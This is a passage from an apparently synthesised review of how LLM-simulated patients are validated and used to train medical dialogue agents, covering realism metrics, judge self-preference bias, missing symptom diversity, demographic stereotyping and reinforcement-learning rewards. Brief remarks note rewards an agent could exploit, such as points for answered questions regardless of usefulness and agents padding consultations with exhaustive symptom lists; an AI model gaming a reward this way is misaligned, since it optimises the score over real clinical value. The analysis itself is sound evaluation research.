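*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, a companion study by some of the same researchers, extends the comparison to ten models on 21 interviews from the same collection, so actors' dialogue is again the standard. All ten models stayed closer to the doctor's question than the human speakers did and used fewer interjections. The models' replies were also more emotional on average, with neutral replies 18 percentage points less common and fear, disgust and sadness more common.

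The human speakers averaged 12.9 words per turn, compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o and 89.7 for Mixtral-8x7B. No model was the most human-like on every measure, and the team did not check whether its measures match people's impressions of realism. For testing an agent, whether simulated patients stick to the question may matter more than their vocabulary, because an agent that relies on patients to volunteer information should do worse with patients who don't.

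Two texts can score high for similarity of meaning when they share a topic but not their content, as a question and its answer do. In the first study, GPT-4o's replies had an average similarity of 0.871 to the human replies, where 1 is the maximum. This is weak evidence that the model gave the right facts, because in the companion study the human replies had a similarity of 0.841, on the same measure, to the questions they answered.

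Reusing the doctor's questions allows a controlled comparison, because every model answers the same ones. But the doctor's lines can then supply facts that the simulated patient has not disclosed. In one published conversation, the doctor asks about a wheeze that the patient has supposedly mentioned. GPT-4o, playing the patient, had not mentioned one, but it replies that it mostly notices the wheeze at night. A dialogue agent would have had to discover the wheeze through its own questions.

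### Comparison with what patients said

Using recordings of real consultations would avoid relying on actors. For *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the records and word-for-word conversations of 150 gastroenterology outpatients. At each turn, they give a model the patient's record, a persona, the conversation so far and the real doctor's next question. Software then compares the model's reply with what the patient said.

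The models' replies did not match the patients' well. The best model without special help, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.20 on one measure, BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of words in the model's reply that also occur in the patient's. Jiang and colleagues found the models too polite, too orderly and emotionally flat.

Low overlap is hard to interpret, however. A patient asked when the pain began might say "Tuesday" where the model says "three days ago". The two answers share no words but could both be right. A model could also copy most of a patient's sentence, leave out "not", and score well. A fair target would be the overlap between two real answers to the same question, such as one patient's answers on two occasions, but the study has no such figure.

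Another problem is that a language model wrote the "patient" replies in about three-quarters of the 591 reference cases. The team had Qwen2.5-72B write these cases to balance the mix of personas, and experts then reviewed them. The same model then did best on word overlap. Results for the 150 real patients alone would be much more informative.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and simulated patients behave over whole conversations about depression, rather than matching individual replies. It tests 14 versions of the simulated patient, using seven language models in each of two designs, one of which is PATIENT-Ψ. The human conversations are acted or crowd-sourced, not recordings of therapy.

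Human messages averaged 18 words, while the averages for the 14 simulated versions ranged from 64 to 319. Against the human average, the terse replies of Eeyore, the fine-tuned patient, look more lifelike than their realism scores suggested. However, Eeyore's developers had trained it on this same collection of conversations.

The simulated patients also improved too fast. Throughout the first 16 turns, over 40% of the human speakers were going over their problem with little reflection. The simulated patients had mostly stopped doing this by about the third turn, and their mood soon improved. An agent meant to support people with depression would probably look more helpful with these patients than it is.

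Larger models did not reliably perform better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced conversations closer to the human ones than the larger gpt-oss-120b did in both designs, and a small Llama model ranked first overall. PATIENT-Ψ clearly outperformed the other design with six of the seven models, so a developer may gain more from improving the instructions than from paying for a larger model.

To check the ranking, 20 mental health professionals read pairs of excerpts and chose the one that sounded more like a real patient. Their majority choice agreed with PSI-Bench 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. However, the versions in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, and the professionals agreed only moderately with one another (0.43). PSI-Bench can probably distinguish a good simulated patient from a poor one, but a developer should not use it to choose between versions ranked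 close together.

### When the judge is a language model

Hoang and colleagues had a language model classify single messages, for example as positive, negative or neutral, and its labels largely matched the professionals' labels. Rating the realism of a whole conversation is a much vaguer task, and a model's realism ratings can be seriously misleading.

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) simulates therapy clients who withhold painful memories until they trust the therapist. GPT-4o played the clients, and GPT-5.4, a later model from the same developer, rated the conversations on five qualities, including realism and the pace of disclosure. Raters with a background in psychology scored 80 of the conversations, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at between 0.09 and 0.37. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

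But noise does not easily explain why GPT-5.4 and the human raters disagreed about one component. The full system chooses the client's emotional reaction and behaviour, which may be resistance, before the client replies. When the team removed this step, human ratings fell on all five qualities, and realism dropped from 4.15 to 3.55 out of 5. GPT-5.4 preferred the version without it on all five, so a developer who relied on its judgments would have removed a step that made the clients more realistic.

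Sabour and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 favours text in the default style of its own model family. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no judge from another family rated the same conversations.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to isolate a judge's bias towards its own model family. It compares the support that one family's answers get from that family's judge with the support the same answers get from other judges, so answer quality cannot explain the difference. In all four families tested, the family's own judge gave more support, by 6.7 percentage points on average, although no judge rated its own output. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar text, but doesn't prove it. The tasks were general and did not involve patients.

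In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in medical consultations. Eight models each played the doctor with the same simulated patients, then ranked all eight versions of each consultation without knowing which model had produced which. On average, a model ranked its own consultation about half a place higher than the other judges did. The judges were scoring the doctor's side, so this bias affects the agent's score, not the patient's realism score. A developer who uses one model family for the patient, the agent and the judge risks both biases. Shawon and colleagues used a judge from another family, but they ran both the patients and the decision aid on GPT-4.1 and acknowledge that the two could share blind spots.

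Choosing a judge from another model family is an easy precaution, but people still need to check its ratings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's scores on 86 samples correlated well with the average of two physicians' scores (0.81), but were nearly five points lower on average. GPT-4o could rank patients roughly as the physicians did, but a pass mark set by physicians would have been too strict if applied to GPT-4o's scores.

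Validators should also test a judge on cases where the right answer is known. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested its judge on 998 real messages from chatbot users, each paired with a language model's reconstruction of the same message. On how much they sounded like a user, the judge gave the real messages an average of 4.07 out of 5 and the reconstructions 2.94. A validator with access to consultation transcripts could run the same test on patients' replies. It would be sensible to include simulated patients that people have already rated as worse, since GPT-5.4 failed on those.

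### One real patient, a thousand times

Even perfect judges of single conversations would miss a large problem if the simulated patients didn't vary as real patients do. Suppose a developer built a simulated patient that answers any question exactly as one particular real patient would, and ran it a thousand times. Every conversation would pass as accurate and realistic, but all of them would represent the same patient.

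Every reply would agree with the case file. Experts would find each transcript realistic, since a real person does talk that way. Judges in a Turing-style test could only guess, and the replies would perfectly match the patient's own recorded answers. Averaging over a thousand transcripts would not change these results.

The invented agent from earlier relies on patients to volunteer a key symptom and scores 68% with real patients. If the developer copies a patient who volunteers the symptom, the agent will score about 90% in simulation, a simulation gap of 22 points. If the developer copies a patient who doesn't, it will score about 50%, a gap of 18 points in the other direction. Both simulated patients get full marks on every check.

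Running more conversations makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. After a thousand runs, a score of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about two points, but that margin applies only to further consultations with the same simulated patient. Comparing transcripts would show whether the simulated patients are too similar. When Hoang and colleagues made this comparison, they found that vocabulary varied less among simulated patients than among people.

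## Checking whether simulated patients vary as real patients do

A language model asked repeatedly to play "a person with moderate depression" may produce nearly the same patient each time, because it tends to produce the typical case. Each simulated patient is plausible, but together they are a poor sample of real patients, whose symptoms differ. One depressed person sleeps badly and has lost interest in things, while another sleeps well but feels worthless and cannot concentrate. An agent that can handle only the typical case would do very well on the simulated patients.

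### Comparing patients with the same score

Symptom questionnaires are a good way to study this variation, because many thousands of people have filled them in. *The Average Patient* mainly uses the PHQ-9, which asks how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. It compares simulated patients with real respondents who had the same total, so that a difference in how ill the two groups were isn't mistaken for a difference in how much they varied.

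People with the same total can have very different symptoms. Suppose that one person answers 1 to all nine questions, while another answers 3 to three of them and 0 to the rest. Both score 9. Their answers differ by two points on three questions and by one point on the other six, which adds up to 12. The study's measure of diversity is the expected value of this sum for two respondents with the same total:

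D(t) = E[ |X₁ − X′₁| + |X₂ − X′₂| + … + |X₉ − X′₉| ]

Here X and X′ are the answer sheets of two people picked at random from the same group, both with total t. X₁ is the first person's answer to question 1. If D is much lower for simulated patients than for real respondents with the same totals, the simulated patients are too alike.

The real PHQ-9 answers came from 41,714 adults in a US national health survey. The study also used seven other questionnaires, on problems such as anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders and physical symptoms. There were eight samples of people in all, including one of older adults in rural China who were entering a depression trial. Each of the 17 models filled in each questionnaire 50 times at each of four severities, using a one-line prompt that named the condition and its severity. Each model then did the same with an added warning that such questionnaires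 contain checks for exaggeration.

At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, pairs of real respondents differed by about 7.4 points. Pairs of patients simulated by GPT-4o differed by 2.4 points, and pairs simulated by GPT-4.1 differed by 0.9.

### The information budget

A model playing a patient has only the persona to go on. Two simulated patients can therefore differ because their personas led to different answers, or because the model happened to answer the same persona differently. The team expresses this as an information budget, measured in bits. An even choice among n options carries log₂ n bits, so a coin toss carries one. The budget is

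H(answers) ≤ I(persona; answers) + [ H(X₁ | persona) + … + H(X₉ | persona) ]

H(answers) is the entropy of the whole answer sheet, which measures how unpredictable the sheet is. I(persona; answers) is how much information from the persona reaches the answers, so it cannot exceed the information in the persona. The terms in brackets add up the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed.

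A persona that names one of four severities contains at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A client description drawn from a set of 400 different ones contains up to log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits, which is enough in principle for every client to answer differently. A persona drawn from Kyung and colleagues' set of 37 contains at most 5.2 bits.

Randomness in individual answers adds little variety to simulated patients. A question with four possible answers could contribute up to 2 bits, but the models averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits per question, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real respondents with the same totals. Over nine questions, the least random model's answers contributed 2.6 bits, equivalent to about six equally likely answer sheets. The most random model reached the equivalent of 97, and real respondents reached between 1,300 and 12,500. Naming one of four severities can at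 most quadruple a model's figure, so even the most random model has the equivalent of fewer than 400 answer sheets to cover everyone from mildly to severely depressed.

The team suspects that a model answers each question at the level typical of the condition and severity in its persona. On the PHQ-9, that would mean answering 1 throughout for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, with totals of 9, 18 and 27. The simulated patients' median totals were 12, 17 and 25, so the idea fits moderate and severe depression fairly well and mild depression less well. It would also explain why the median for moderate depression is above the PHQ-9's range of 10 to 14 for that severity. Moderately depressed people usually lack some symptoms altogether, so they score lower than a patient who has every symptom to a moderate degree.

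### Symptoms that nobody lacks

Between 99% and 100% of simulated responses with depression totals from 15 to 24 reported all of the first eight symptoms. (The ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm.) Among real respondents with the same totals, 47% to 60% did, depending on which model's totals they were matched to. Results on the anxiety questionnaire were almost identical, with 99% to 100% of simulated responses reporting all seven symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real ones.

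Across the questionnaires and samples, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients with the same totals. Participants in the Chinese trial, who are a better comparison for people seeking treatment than the general public is, varied 3.2 to 8.2 times as much. Of these participants, 2.5% reported all nine depression symptoms, compared with 5.0% of Americans with the same totals, so clinical patients may differ even more from the typical simulated patient than the general public does.

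On some questionnaires, the models often left out symptoms that seem atypical. For example, they reported fainting in 21% of their responses to a questionnaire on physical symptoms, while 76% of real respondents with the same total scores reported it. An agent that never asked about fainting would score almost as well on these simulated patients as one that did.

People who pretend to be ill do not produce the same pattern. The team reanalysed a study in which 39 uninjured university students faked an injury on a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, supposedly to get a tuition deduction. Compared with genuinely injured students with the same total scores, the students faking an injury answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often, while models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

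Uninjured students who answered honestly scored 0.99 on the same comparison, so the feigning students' score doesn't show that they were skilled at faking. People seem to distribute a given total over the symptoms in much the same way whether they are ill, well or pretending, but the models do not. When asked to feign an injury, 15 of the 17 models raised both their total and their share of "extremely" answers, while the students who feigned had no higher totals than the injured students. The human evidence comes from one small study, but it suggests that people acting a part could supply variety that prompted models lack.

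### What the missing variation does to a test

To see how this affects an evaluation, the team ran interviews in which a model played the patient and answered scripted questions about each of the nine symptoms. A second model then read the transcript and filled in the PHQ-9. The script and the second model together served as a simple assessment agent.

Simulated patients given a real survey respondent's answers as private background lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. The agent was right about whether a symptom was present or absent 96% to 98% of the time for these patients, whereas an agent that reported every symptom as present would have scored 81%. Patients given only a severity label seemed to lack just 0% to 0.3% of symptoms, so an agent that reported every symptom as present would have done as well as the real one. Testing on these patients would therefore not show whether an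 agent overdiagnoses because it fails to recognise when symptoms are absent.

The rater was a language model, so it might have reported symptoms that the transcripts did not show. Five graduate students without clinical training therefore rated 64 of the transcripts. They too found all eight symptoms in each of the 14 interviews with label-only patients.

The same patients made the agent look worse at judging severity. It placed 42% to 61% of patients with real profiles in the right severity range, but only 20% to 26% of those with a label. Nearly all patients labelled mild to moderately severe had described more severe symptoms than their label indicated, and the scoring counted the mismatch as the agent's error. One fault in the simulated patients can therefore hide a real weakness in one skill while making another skill look weaker than it is, and a validator who saw only an overall score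 might miss both effects.

Lack of variation among simulated patients can also distort what a model learns from them. The team trained a small statistical model to predict, from a respondent's first eight answers, whether the person would report thoughts of death or self-harm. When trained on simulated patients, the model predicted a 73% to 99% chance for people whose eight answers totalled 15 or more. The share who actually reported such thoughts was between 38.5% and 57.5%. Adjusting the predictions with data from 1,000 real respondents largely corrected the percentages.

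### Which remedies helped

The team tried several ways to make the simulated patients more varied, using seven of the models. The table gives the median diversity as a percentage of the diversity among real respondents with the same totals.

| What the model received | Diversity on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| The same, with a name, age, job and source of stress | 23% |
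| The same line, with a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total in place of the severity | 35% |
| A counselling intake form | 39% |
| A persona written with clinical psychologists | 41% |
| Five real answer sheets from the same severity range | 48% |

Adding a biography to a persona does little to vary the symptoms. A model told that the patient is a recently divorced teacher may still give that teacher the same depression as everyone else. Answers on the intake forms also varied too little. When the 17 models played 400 different clients, only 43% to 68% of the answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people with the same totals. Larger models did not reliably produce more variety, and turning on reasoning did not solve the problem. None of the 52 configurations tested exceeded 57% of the diversity found in real people.

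The most effective remedy was to give the model a real respondent's answers to put into words, instead of letting it choose the symptoms. Ratings from these interviews had a diversity of 3.30 to 4.91, compared with 0.36 to 1.01 for label-only patients. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in the original profiles.

Some of the remaining variation was lost because the simulated patients overstated mild symptoms. When a profile listed a symptom on "several days", the model rater scored it higher in 91% of cases and the graduate students did so in 75%. The students' scores suggest that the patients' wording was partly responsible. Developers using this method should check that simulated patients describe mild symptoms as mild.

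Real profiles require detailed data about individuals, which a developer may not be allowed to use. Profiles drawn from a statistical model of the survey answers restored a similar amount of variation, but they did not reproduce all the relationships between symptoms. For instance, among real respondents with the same total, those who have trouble sleeping also tend to have fatigue.

D cannot detect that kind of error because it depends only on how often patients give each answer to each question. A developer could raise it by changing answers at random. The team tried this, adding noise until the simulated patients varied as much as real people. The relationships between the simulated patients' symptoms then had almost no resemblance to those in the national survey (a correlation of 0.01 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.77 for samples of real respondents). Such patients would pass a check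 on diversity despite having combinations of symptoms that make little clinical sense.

### From questionnaires to dialogue

The lack of variation found on forms also appeared in the interviews, at least when a script asked about every symptom. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how simulated patients differ in what they volunteer, how long they hold something back or how they respond to a clumsy question. Patients could vary realistically in their symptoms and still all disclose them at the first opportunity. The interviews also used published personas without the dialogue software built for them, and that software might add some variety.

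For physical illness, a detailed case file specifies the patient's symptoms much as a real symptom profile does, so the main symptoms should vary as much as the case files do. But the model may invent details that the file leaves out, as Llama 3.3 70B often did for Kyung and colleagues' patients. If a model fills those gaps as the models filled in questionnaires, the invented details will be typical of the disease and will make a patient with an unusual presentation look more like a textbook case. Nobody seems to have measured this directly.

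### When a demographic label adds a stereotype

Another way to vary simulated patients is to give them different ages, sexes, levels of education or ethnic backgrounds. This adds to the information budget, which limits how much patients can differ but does not ensure that they differ as real patients do. A model given "low education" and no further detail may give every such patient the same behaviour it associates with the group.

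Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, tested this with the notes patients receive when they leave hospital. They recruited 99 people online, gave each person three of four notes, and asked ten questions about each note. Eight were about facts, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis, and two asked how clear or difficult the note was. Four language models then answered the same questions while role-playing people with a specified education, sex, age, ethnicity and history of medical visits.

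Claude Sonnet 4.5's less educated personas rated the notes lower than real readers without a college degree did. On clarity, the personas usually chose the second- or third-lowest of five ratings, while the readers most often chose the highest for three of the four notes. On the other question, the personas chose the second-worst answer and the readers the second-best. Across all the ratings, the most common answers of personas and readers differed by an average of 1.63 steps for less educated people and 0.75 for more educated people. Two random halves of the less educated readers differed by only 0.38 steps, so the 1.63-step gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

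The finding does not apply to every model. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the two education groups almost equally badly, and GPT-5.2 matched less educated readers slightly better. Each average also rests on only eight ratings, two for each note, so changing one rating by one step moves the average by 0.125. A validator should test each model for stereotyping rather than assume that it is always present or always runs in the same direction.

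Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake on questions of fact. For three of the notes, its personas nearly always said they could identify items such as the diagnosis, while 54% to 87% of readers said the note did not provide them. So the personas predicted discomfort that less educated readers did not report, and missed confusion that readers in general did report. Ma and colleagues think the model finds information that lay readers overlook, and that requiring a bare multiple-choice answer discouraged it from expressing doubt. Their readers were only imagining themselves as patients, and people who are ill and have just left hospital might find the notes even harder.

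The human answers also show why a label such as education level is a poor source of variation. Readers with and without a degree had the same most common answer to 33 of the 40 questions, but two readers with the same level of education who rated the same note agreed only 37% to 38% of the time. Most of the variation was within the groups, so a label can't account for it.

A model can stereotype patients and still match how often they volunteer a symptom overall. Suppose that patients come from two groups of equal size, and that 60% of one group and 40% of the other volunteer a key symptom, so half of all patients do. A model that exaggerates the difference might make everyone in the first group volunteer it and nobody in the second. Half of the simulated patients would still volunteer the symptom, but group membership would account for all of the variance among them, compared with 4% among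 the real patients.

*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) reports an audit of simulated patients for medical students. The researchers chose a consultation about whether a patient should take medicine to prevent HIV infection. They combined six demographic factors in 216 ways and ran 20 conversations for each combination, 4,320 in total. Anal sex featured in the cases of 100% of simulated gay men, 83% of simulated bisexual men and 3% of simulated heterosexual men.

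Some difference between these groups is realistic, but in the simulation they barely overlap. An agent that guessed sexual behaviour from orientation, without ever asking about it, would be right about every gay man and 97% of the heterosexual men. It would be wrong about people who do not fit the pattern, and the simulation includes hardly any of them.

The audit also examined the written cases separately from the live role-play, and found that biases in the two can cancel out. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the cases but played them as lighter drinkers in conversation, so the dialogue showed neither bias. A validator who checked only the dialogue would have missed both. If the developer later kept the cases but changed the model that plays them, the bias in the cases could appear in the results with no obvious cause.

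*Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts* had two older OpenAI models invent 250 British patients each, and compared their age, sex and ethnicity with those of the UK population. Checking these proportions is useful, but a set of patients could match the census exactly even if everyone in each group had the same personality.

### A procedure for comparing populations

These studies suggest a way to check a set of simulated patients against real ones before relying on its scores.

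1. **Choose the real patients and set some aside.** They should resemble the agent's intended users. They should also have been talking to a machine if possible, since people tell a chatbot less than they tell a doctor. Keep about half of them out of all design work. The team behind *The Average Patient* took its example answer sheets from one half of the survey respondents and made its comparisons with the other half.

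2. **List the behaviours that could change the agent's result.** These might include which symptoms a patient has, which of them the patient volunteers, and how many questions it takes to bring out a key fact. Label real and simulated conversations by the same rules, preferably without knowing which are which.

3. **Compare like with like.** Match patients on diagnosis and severity. Where few real patients have exactly the same score, a narrow range of scores will do. The questions need to match as well, because a patient who faces better questions will disclose more. The simplest solution is to use the same agent for both groups, or the same fixed script.

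4. **Compare frequencies, then spread, then combinations.** Find out how often each behaviour occurs, and then how much two patients with the same illness differ, using D or something similar. After that, check which behaviours occur together. Real patients with a poor memory may also be the ones who take the most medicines, and an agent could fail on that combination while coping with either alone. Look through the real conversations, too, for behaviour with no simulated counterpart.

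5. **Measure how much real patients differ from one another.** Split them into random halves, compare the halves with the same measure, and repeat. Ma and colleagues did this 200 times. A difference between simulated and real patients means little unless it is clearly larger than the usual difference between halves. A small sample can make almost any simulation pass. If 45% of 40 real patients volunteer a symptom, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points, so the check would catch simulated patients who volunteer it 80% of the time but not those who do so 55% of the time. With 400 real patients, the margin falls to about five points.

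6. **Repeat the comparison within groups.** For each group that matters, compare both the average and the spread with those of real members of the group. Do this for the case files first and the conversations afterwards, so that opposite biases cannot hide each other. Some groups will be too small to support a conclusion, as with the three frequent emergency visitors among Ma and colleagues' readers. The validator should then report that group as unchecked.

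7. **Correct the simulation and test it on the patients set aside.** If the case mix is wrong, draw the cases to match real data. Shawon and colleagues, for example, selected their simulated patients with depression using figures on antidepressant response from All of Us, a large US research programme. If the patients are too alike, replace labels with symptom profiles and specify disclosure patient by patient. Where a behaviour occurs at the wrong frequency, reweighting the conversations may be enough, but if it never occurs in the simulation, there is nothing to reweight.

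## Training a medical dialogue agent on simulated patients

Developers use simulated patients to train dialogue agents as well as to test them. Flaws in the simulation matter more in training, because over thousands of conversations the agent comes to rely more on any habit that happens to work on simulated patients. It may then improve a great deal with those patients and much less, or not at all, with real ones.

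### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on simulated patients repeats four steps:

1. Draw a case. Software picks a case file and a persona and gives them to the simulated patient, but not to the agent.
2. Hold the conversation. The agent asks questions and the simulated patient replies, until the agent submits its conclusions or reaches a limit on length.
3. Grade it. A grader that knows the true diagnosis scores the agent's conclusions, and usually the transcript too. This score is the reward.
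4. Adjust the agent. Software changes the model's internal settings to make the choices in high-scoring conversations more likely.

The last step needs a standard for what counts as a high score, because some cases are harder than others. Most recent medical systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the agent attempt the same case several times and compares the rewards. For example, if four attempts earn rewards of 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 and −0.4, subtracting their average (1.4) and dividing by their standard deviation (about 1.08) gives 0.93, 0.56, 0.19 and −1.67. The software then makes the agent's wording in the first three conversations more likely, especially in the first, and its wording in the fourth less likely. A hard case lowers all four rewards, so its difficulty doesn't count against the agent.

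If every attempt at a case earns the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that case. Training therefore teaches only behaviour that changes the reward with the simulated patients and grader used.

Basic GRPO also gives every word in a conversation equal credit. As Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, point out, a pointless question in a successful conversation then earns as much as the question that settled the diagnosis, and long questions earn more in total than short ones. They instead split each case file into single facts and pay the agent for uncovering them:

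reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + β × (total value of the facts uncovered)

Here α and β set the balance between the two parts. The value of a fact depends on how much it raises the model's estimated probability of the right answer, averaged over the combinations of facts the model might already have. This average is a Shapley value, from game theory. Averaging matters because some facts are informative only together. In appendicitis, for example, tenderness in the lower right abdomen is more informative alongside a raised white blood cell count.

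Training can change which information an agent requests, when it stops asking and what it does next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) isolates these effects using deterministic simulators, for which the researchers know the best possible strategy. Such simulators make it easier to see what an agent learns from a reward, but they are less clinically realistic.

### From self-play to reinforcement learning

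Google's AMIE first learned from simulated patients through self-play, in which language models play both sides of a consultation. Its developers then fine-tuned it on the resulting dialogues, without rewarding it for how a whole consultation turned out. *ResidencyRL* argues that this kind of turn-by-turn training can't teach an agent when to stop taking a history or how to reach a diagnosis efficiently. A later version of AMIE, built for repeat visits, added reinforcement learning from human feedback.

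Several teams have since applied reinforcement learning to medical conversations. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe DoctorAgent-RL in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Doctor-R1* (2025) adds a store of past conversations that the agent can draw on as it learns. The Chinese company Baichuan trained two models, M2 and M3, with more elaborate grading. The table compares them with *ResidencyRL*, and most of the details come from that paper's own survey of the field.

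| System | Length of a training conversation | Simulated patient | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoctorAgent-RL | Up to 10 turns | Qwen2.5-7B, using profiles built from real consultations | Pays the agent for each question the patient answers |
| *Doctor-R1* | About 10 turns | Qwen3-8B | Retrieves past conversations during training |
| Baichuan-M2 | Fragments of a consultation | Based on medical records | A language model writes scoring criteria for each fragment |
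| Baichuan-M3 | About 21 turns on average | Passive personality | Separate rewards for questioning, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and final diagnosis |
| *ResidencyRL* | Up to 60 messages and 8 other actions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | One reward for the whole consultation, including the treatment plan and notes |

In DoctorAgent-RL, the simulated patient's replies affect the agent's reward and so can shape what it learns. The agent gains 1 point whenever the patient answers a question normally and loses 2 whenever the patient refuses. It also earns up to 5 points for its diagnosis and up to 5 for its recommendations, depending on how many words they share with the reference answers. It loses 2 points for each badly formatted question, and 5 if it runs out of turns without giving a diagnosis.

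Feng and colleagues chose word matching because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than scoring by a language model. But "heart attack" shares no words with "myocardial infarction", so a correct diagnosis could score nothing. The reward for questions is a bigger concern. Nine answered questions earn 9 points, almost as much as a perfect diagnosis with perfect recommendations, whether or not the answers reveal anything useful. What counts as a good question therefore depends partly on whether the simulated patient answers it. Ding and colleagues' reward is better in this respect because it gives no points for a question that uncovers nothing new.

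The patients' symptoms may also be too typical. When Feng and colleagues turned real consultations into patient profiles, they used the known diagnosis to add symptoms that the doctor had not asked about. This fills gaps in the records, but it probably makes unusual cases look more like textbook ones.

The team also tested the trained agent with 20 real patients, aged from their 20s to their 80s, who consulted it online about their own health problems. Between them they had 15 common types of disease. Professional evaluators scored the dialogues, and the agent's diagnosis exactly matched the reference diagnosis in 14 of the 20 cases (70%).

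Feng and colleagues conclude that their system bridges the gap between simulation and reality, but their test is too small and limited to support that. The 95% confidence interval for 14 successes out of 20 runs from about 48% to 85%. The paper describes no comparison with doctors, other agents or the same model before training, so it is unclear whether practice on simulated patients helped. The main text also doesn't explain how the team established the reference diagnoses. The size of the gap between simulation and reality is unknown too, because the agent's main score in simulation, 53.9%, averages a language model's marks for diagnoses and recommendations instead of counting exact matches.

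In the human evaluation of *Doctor-R1*, five people without medical training judged the agent from a patient's perspective, and two licensed physicians judged its clinical skills. Such ratings can show that a consultation looks competent and pleasant, but the raters were not consulting the agent about their own illnesses.

### ResidencyRL's reward

*ResidencyRL* trains Gemini 3.5 Flash on complete consultations. The same model plays the patients, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases and grades the results. Of the roughly 57,000 cases, 49,870 are ordinary telehealth consultations and 5,000 are history-taking cases with a hidden fact, like the lisinopril case.

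The remaining 2,583 cases are adversarial. A patient might play down the symptoms of a heart attack, blame them on something harmless and resist going to hospital. The cases have three levels of difficulty, ranging from patients who give in after one direct question to patients who keep up the deception over several turns and deflect direct questions. These cases make up only 2% of the training mix.

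At the end of each consultation, the agent submits a diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, an urgency level, a management plan, clinical notes and a summary for the patient. The reward is

R = 3 × (2D + 3M + H + C + N + S) / 9 − penalties

D stands for diagnosis, M for management, H for history-taking, C for communication, N for clinical notes and S for conversational style. Each runs from 0 to 1. For most items, the grader gives a mark from 1 to 5, and the software converts it to this range by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. Penalties can total at most 3, so the reward lies between −3 and 3.

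Suppose an agent scores 4 out of 5 on everything. Each part of the reward is then 0.75, for a total of 2.25. Raising the management score to 5 would add 0.25, while raising the communication score to 5 would add only about 0.08. These weights are a judgement about what matters, and a developer might reasonably choose different ones, for example when building an agent for anxious patients.

The penalties are large by comparison. The agent loses 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for recommending something harmful. In adversarial cases, it also loses 2 points for failing to ask a required question and 3 for missing a red flag (a sign of possible danger) or assigning too low an urgency. One missed red flag would therefore turn the reward of 2.25 into −0.75. However, the penalties for missing red flags and assigning too low an urgency apply only in adversarial cases, which make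 up 2% of the training mix. In the other cases, these mistakes can lower the ordinary marks and may also incur a general safety penalty of only 1 point.

The team also had to penalize long consultations, because without a penalty the agent worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of testing likely explanations. The penalty starts at 0.1 at 30 turns and reaches 1.0 at 40. Even with the penalty, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23 over the first 100 training steps.

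### What the training improved

The team compared the trained agent with the original model on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new adversarial ones. The table gives the adversarial results.

| Result on 200 adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis marked 4 or 5 out of 5 | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
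| Took a contraindicated (potentially harmful) action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The agent clearly became more thorough, but it still missed a red flag in nearly a third of these deliberately difficult cases. The fall in contraindicated actions could be due to chance, and under-triage did not improve (eight cases before training and nine after). On ordinary cases, the share of diagnoses marked 4 or 5 rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%, which could also be due to chance. The mark for asking about a patient's social life and habits roughly doubled, but only from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5.

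This test used the same case generator and grading system as training. The team removed cases with wording too similar to the training set, which guards against the agent memorising cases but not against it learning habits that suit the generator or the grader. *ResidencyRL* therefore treats these results mainly as a check that the agent learned what the reward was meant to teach.

Some of the improvement is possible without reinforcement learning. When the team added five of the best training conversations to the original model's instructions, its history-taking score on ordinary cases rose from 0.40 to 0.52, compared with 0.62 for the trained agent. The examples raised the management score only from 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the trained agent, and did not improve diagnosis.

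Tests with different cases and a different patient simulator are better evidence that the agent's skills transfer, although the patients are still simulated. On AgentClinic, which shares an author with *ResidencyRL*, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on 215 cases based on exam questions, and from 53.5% to 60.0% on 200 cases based on hospital records. Neither increase was statistically significant.

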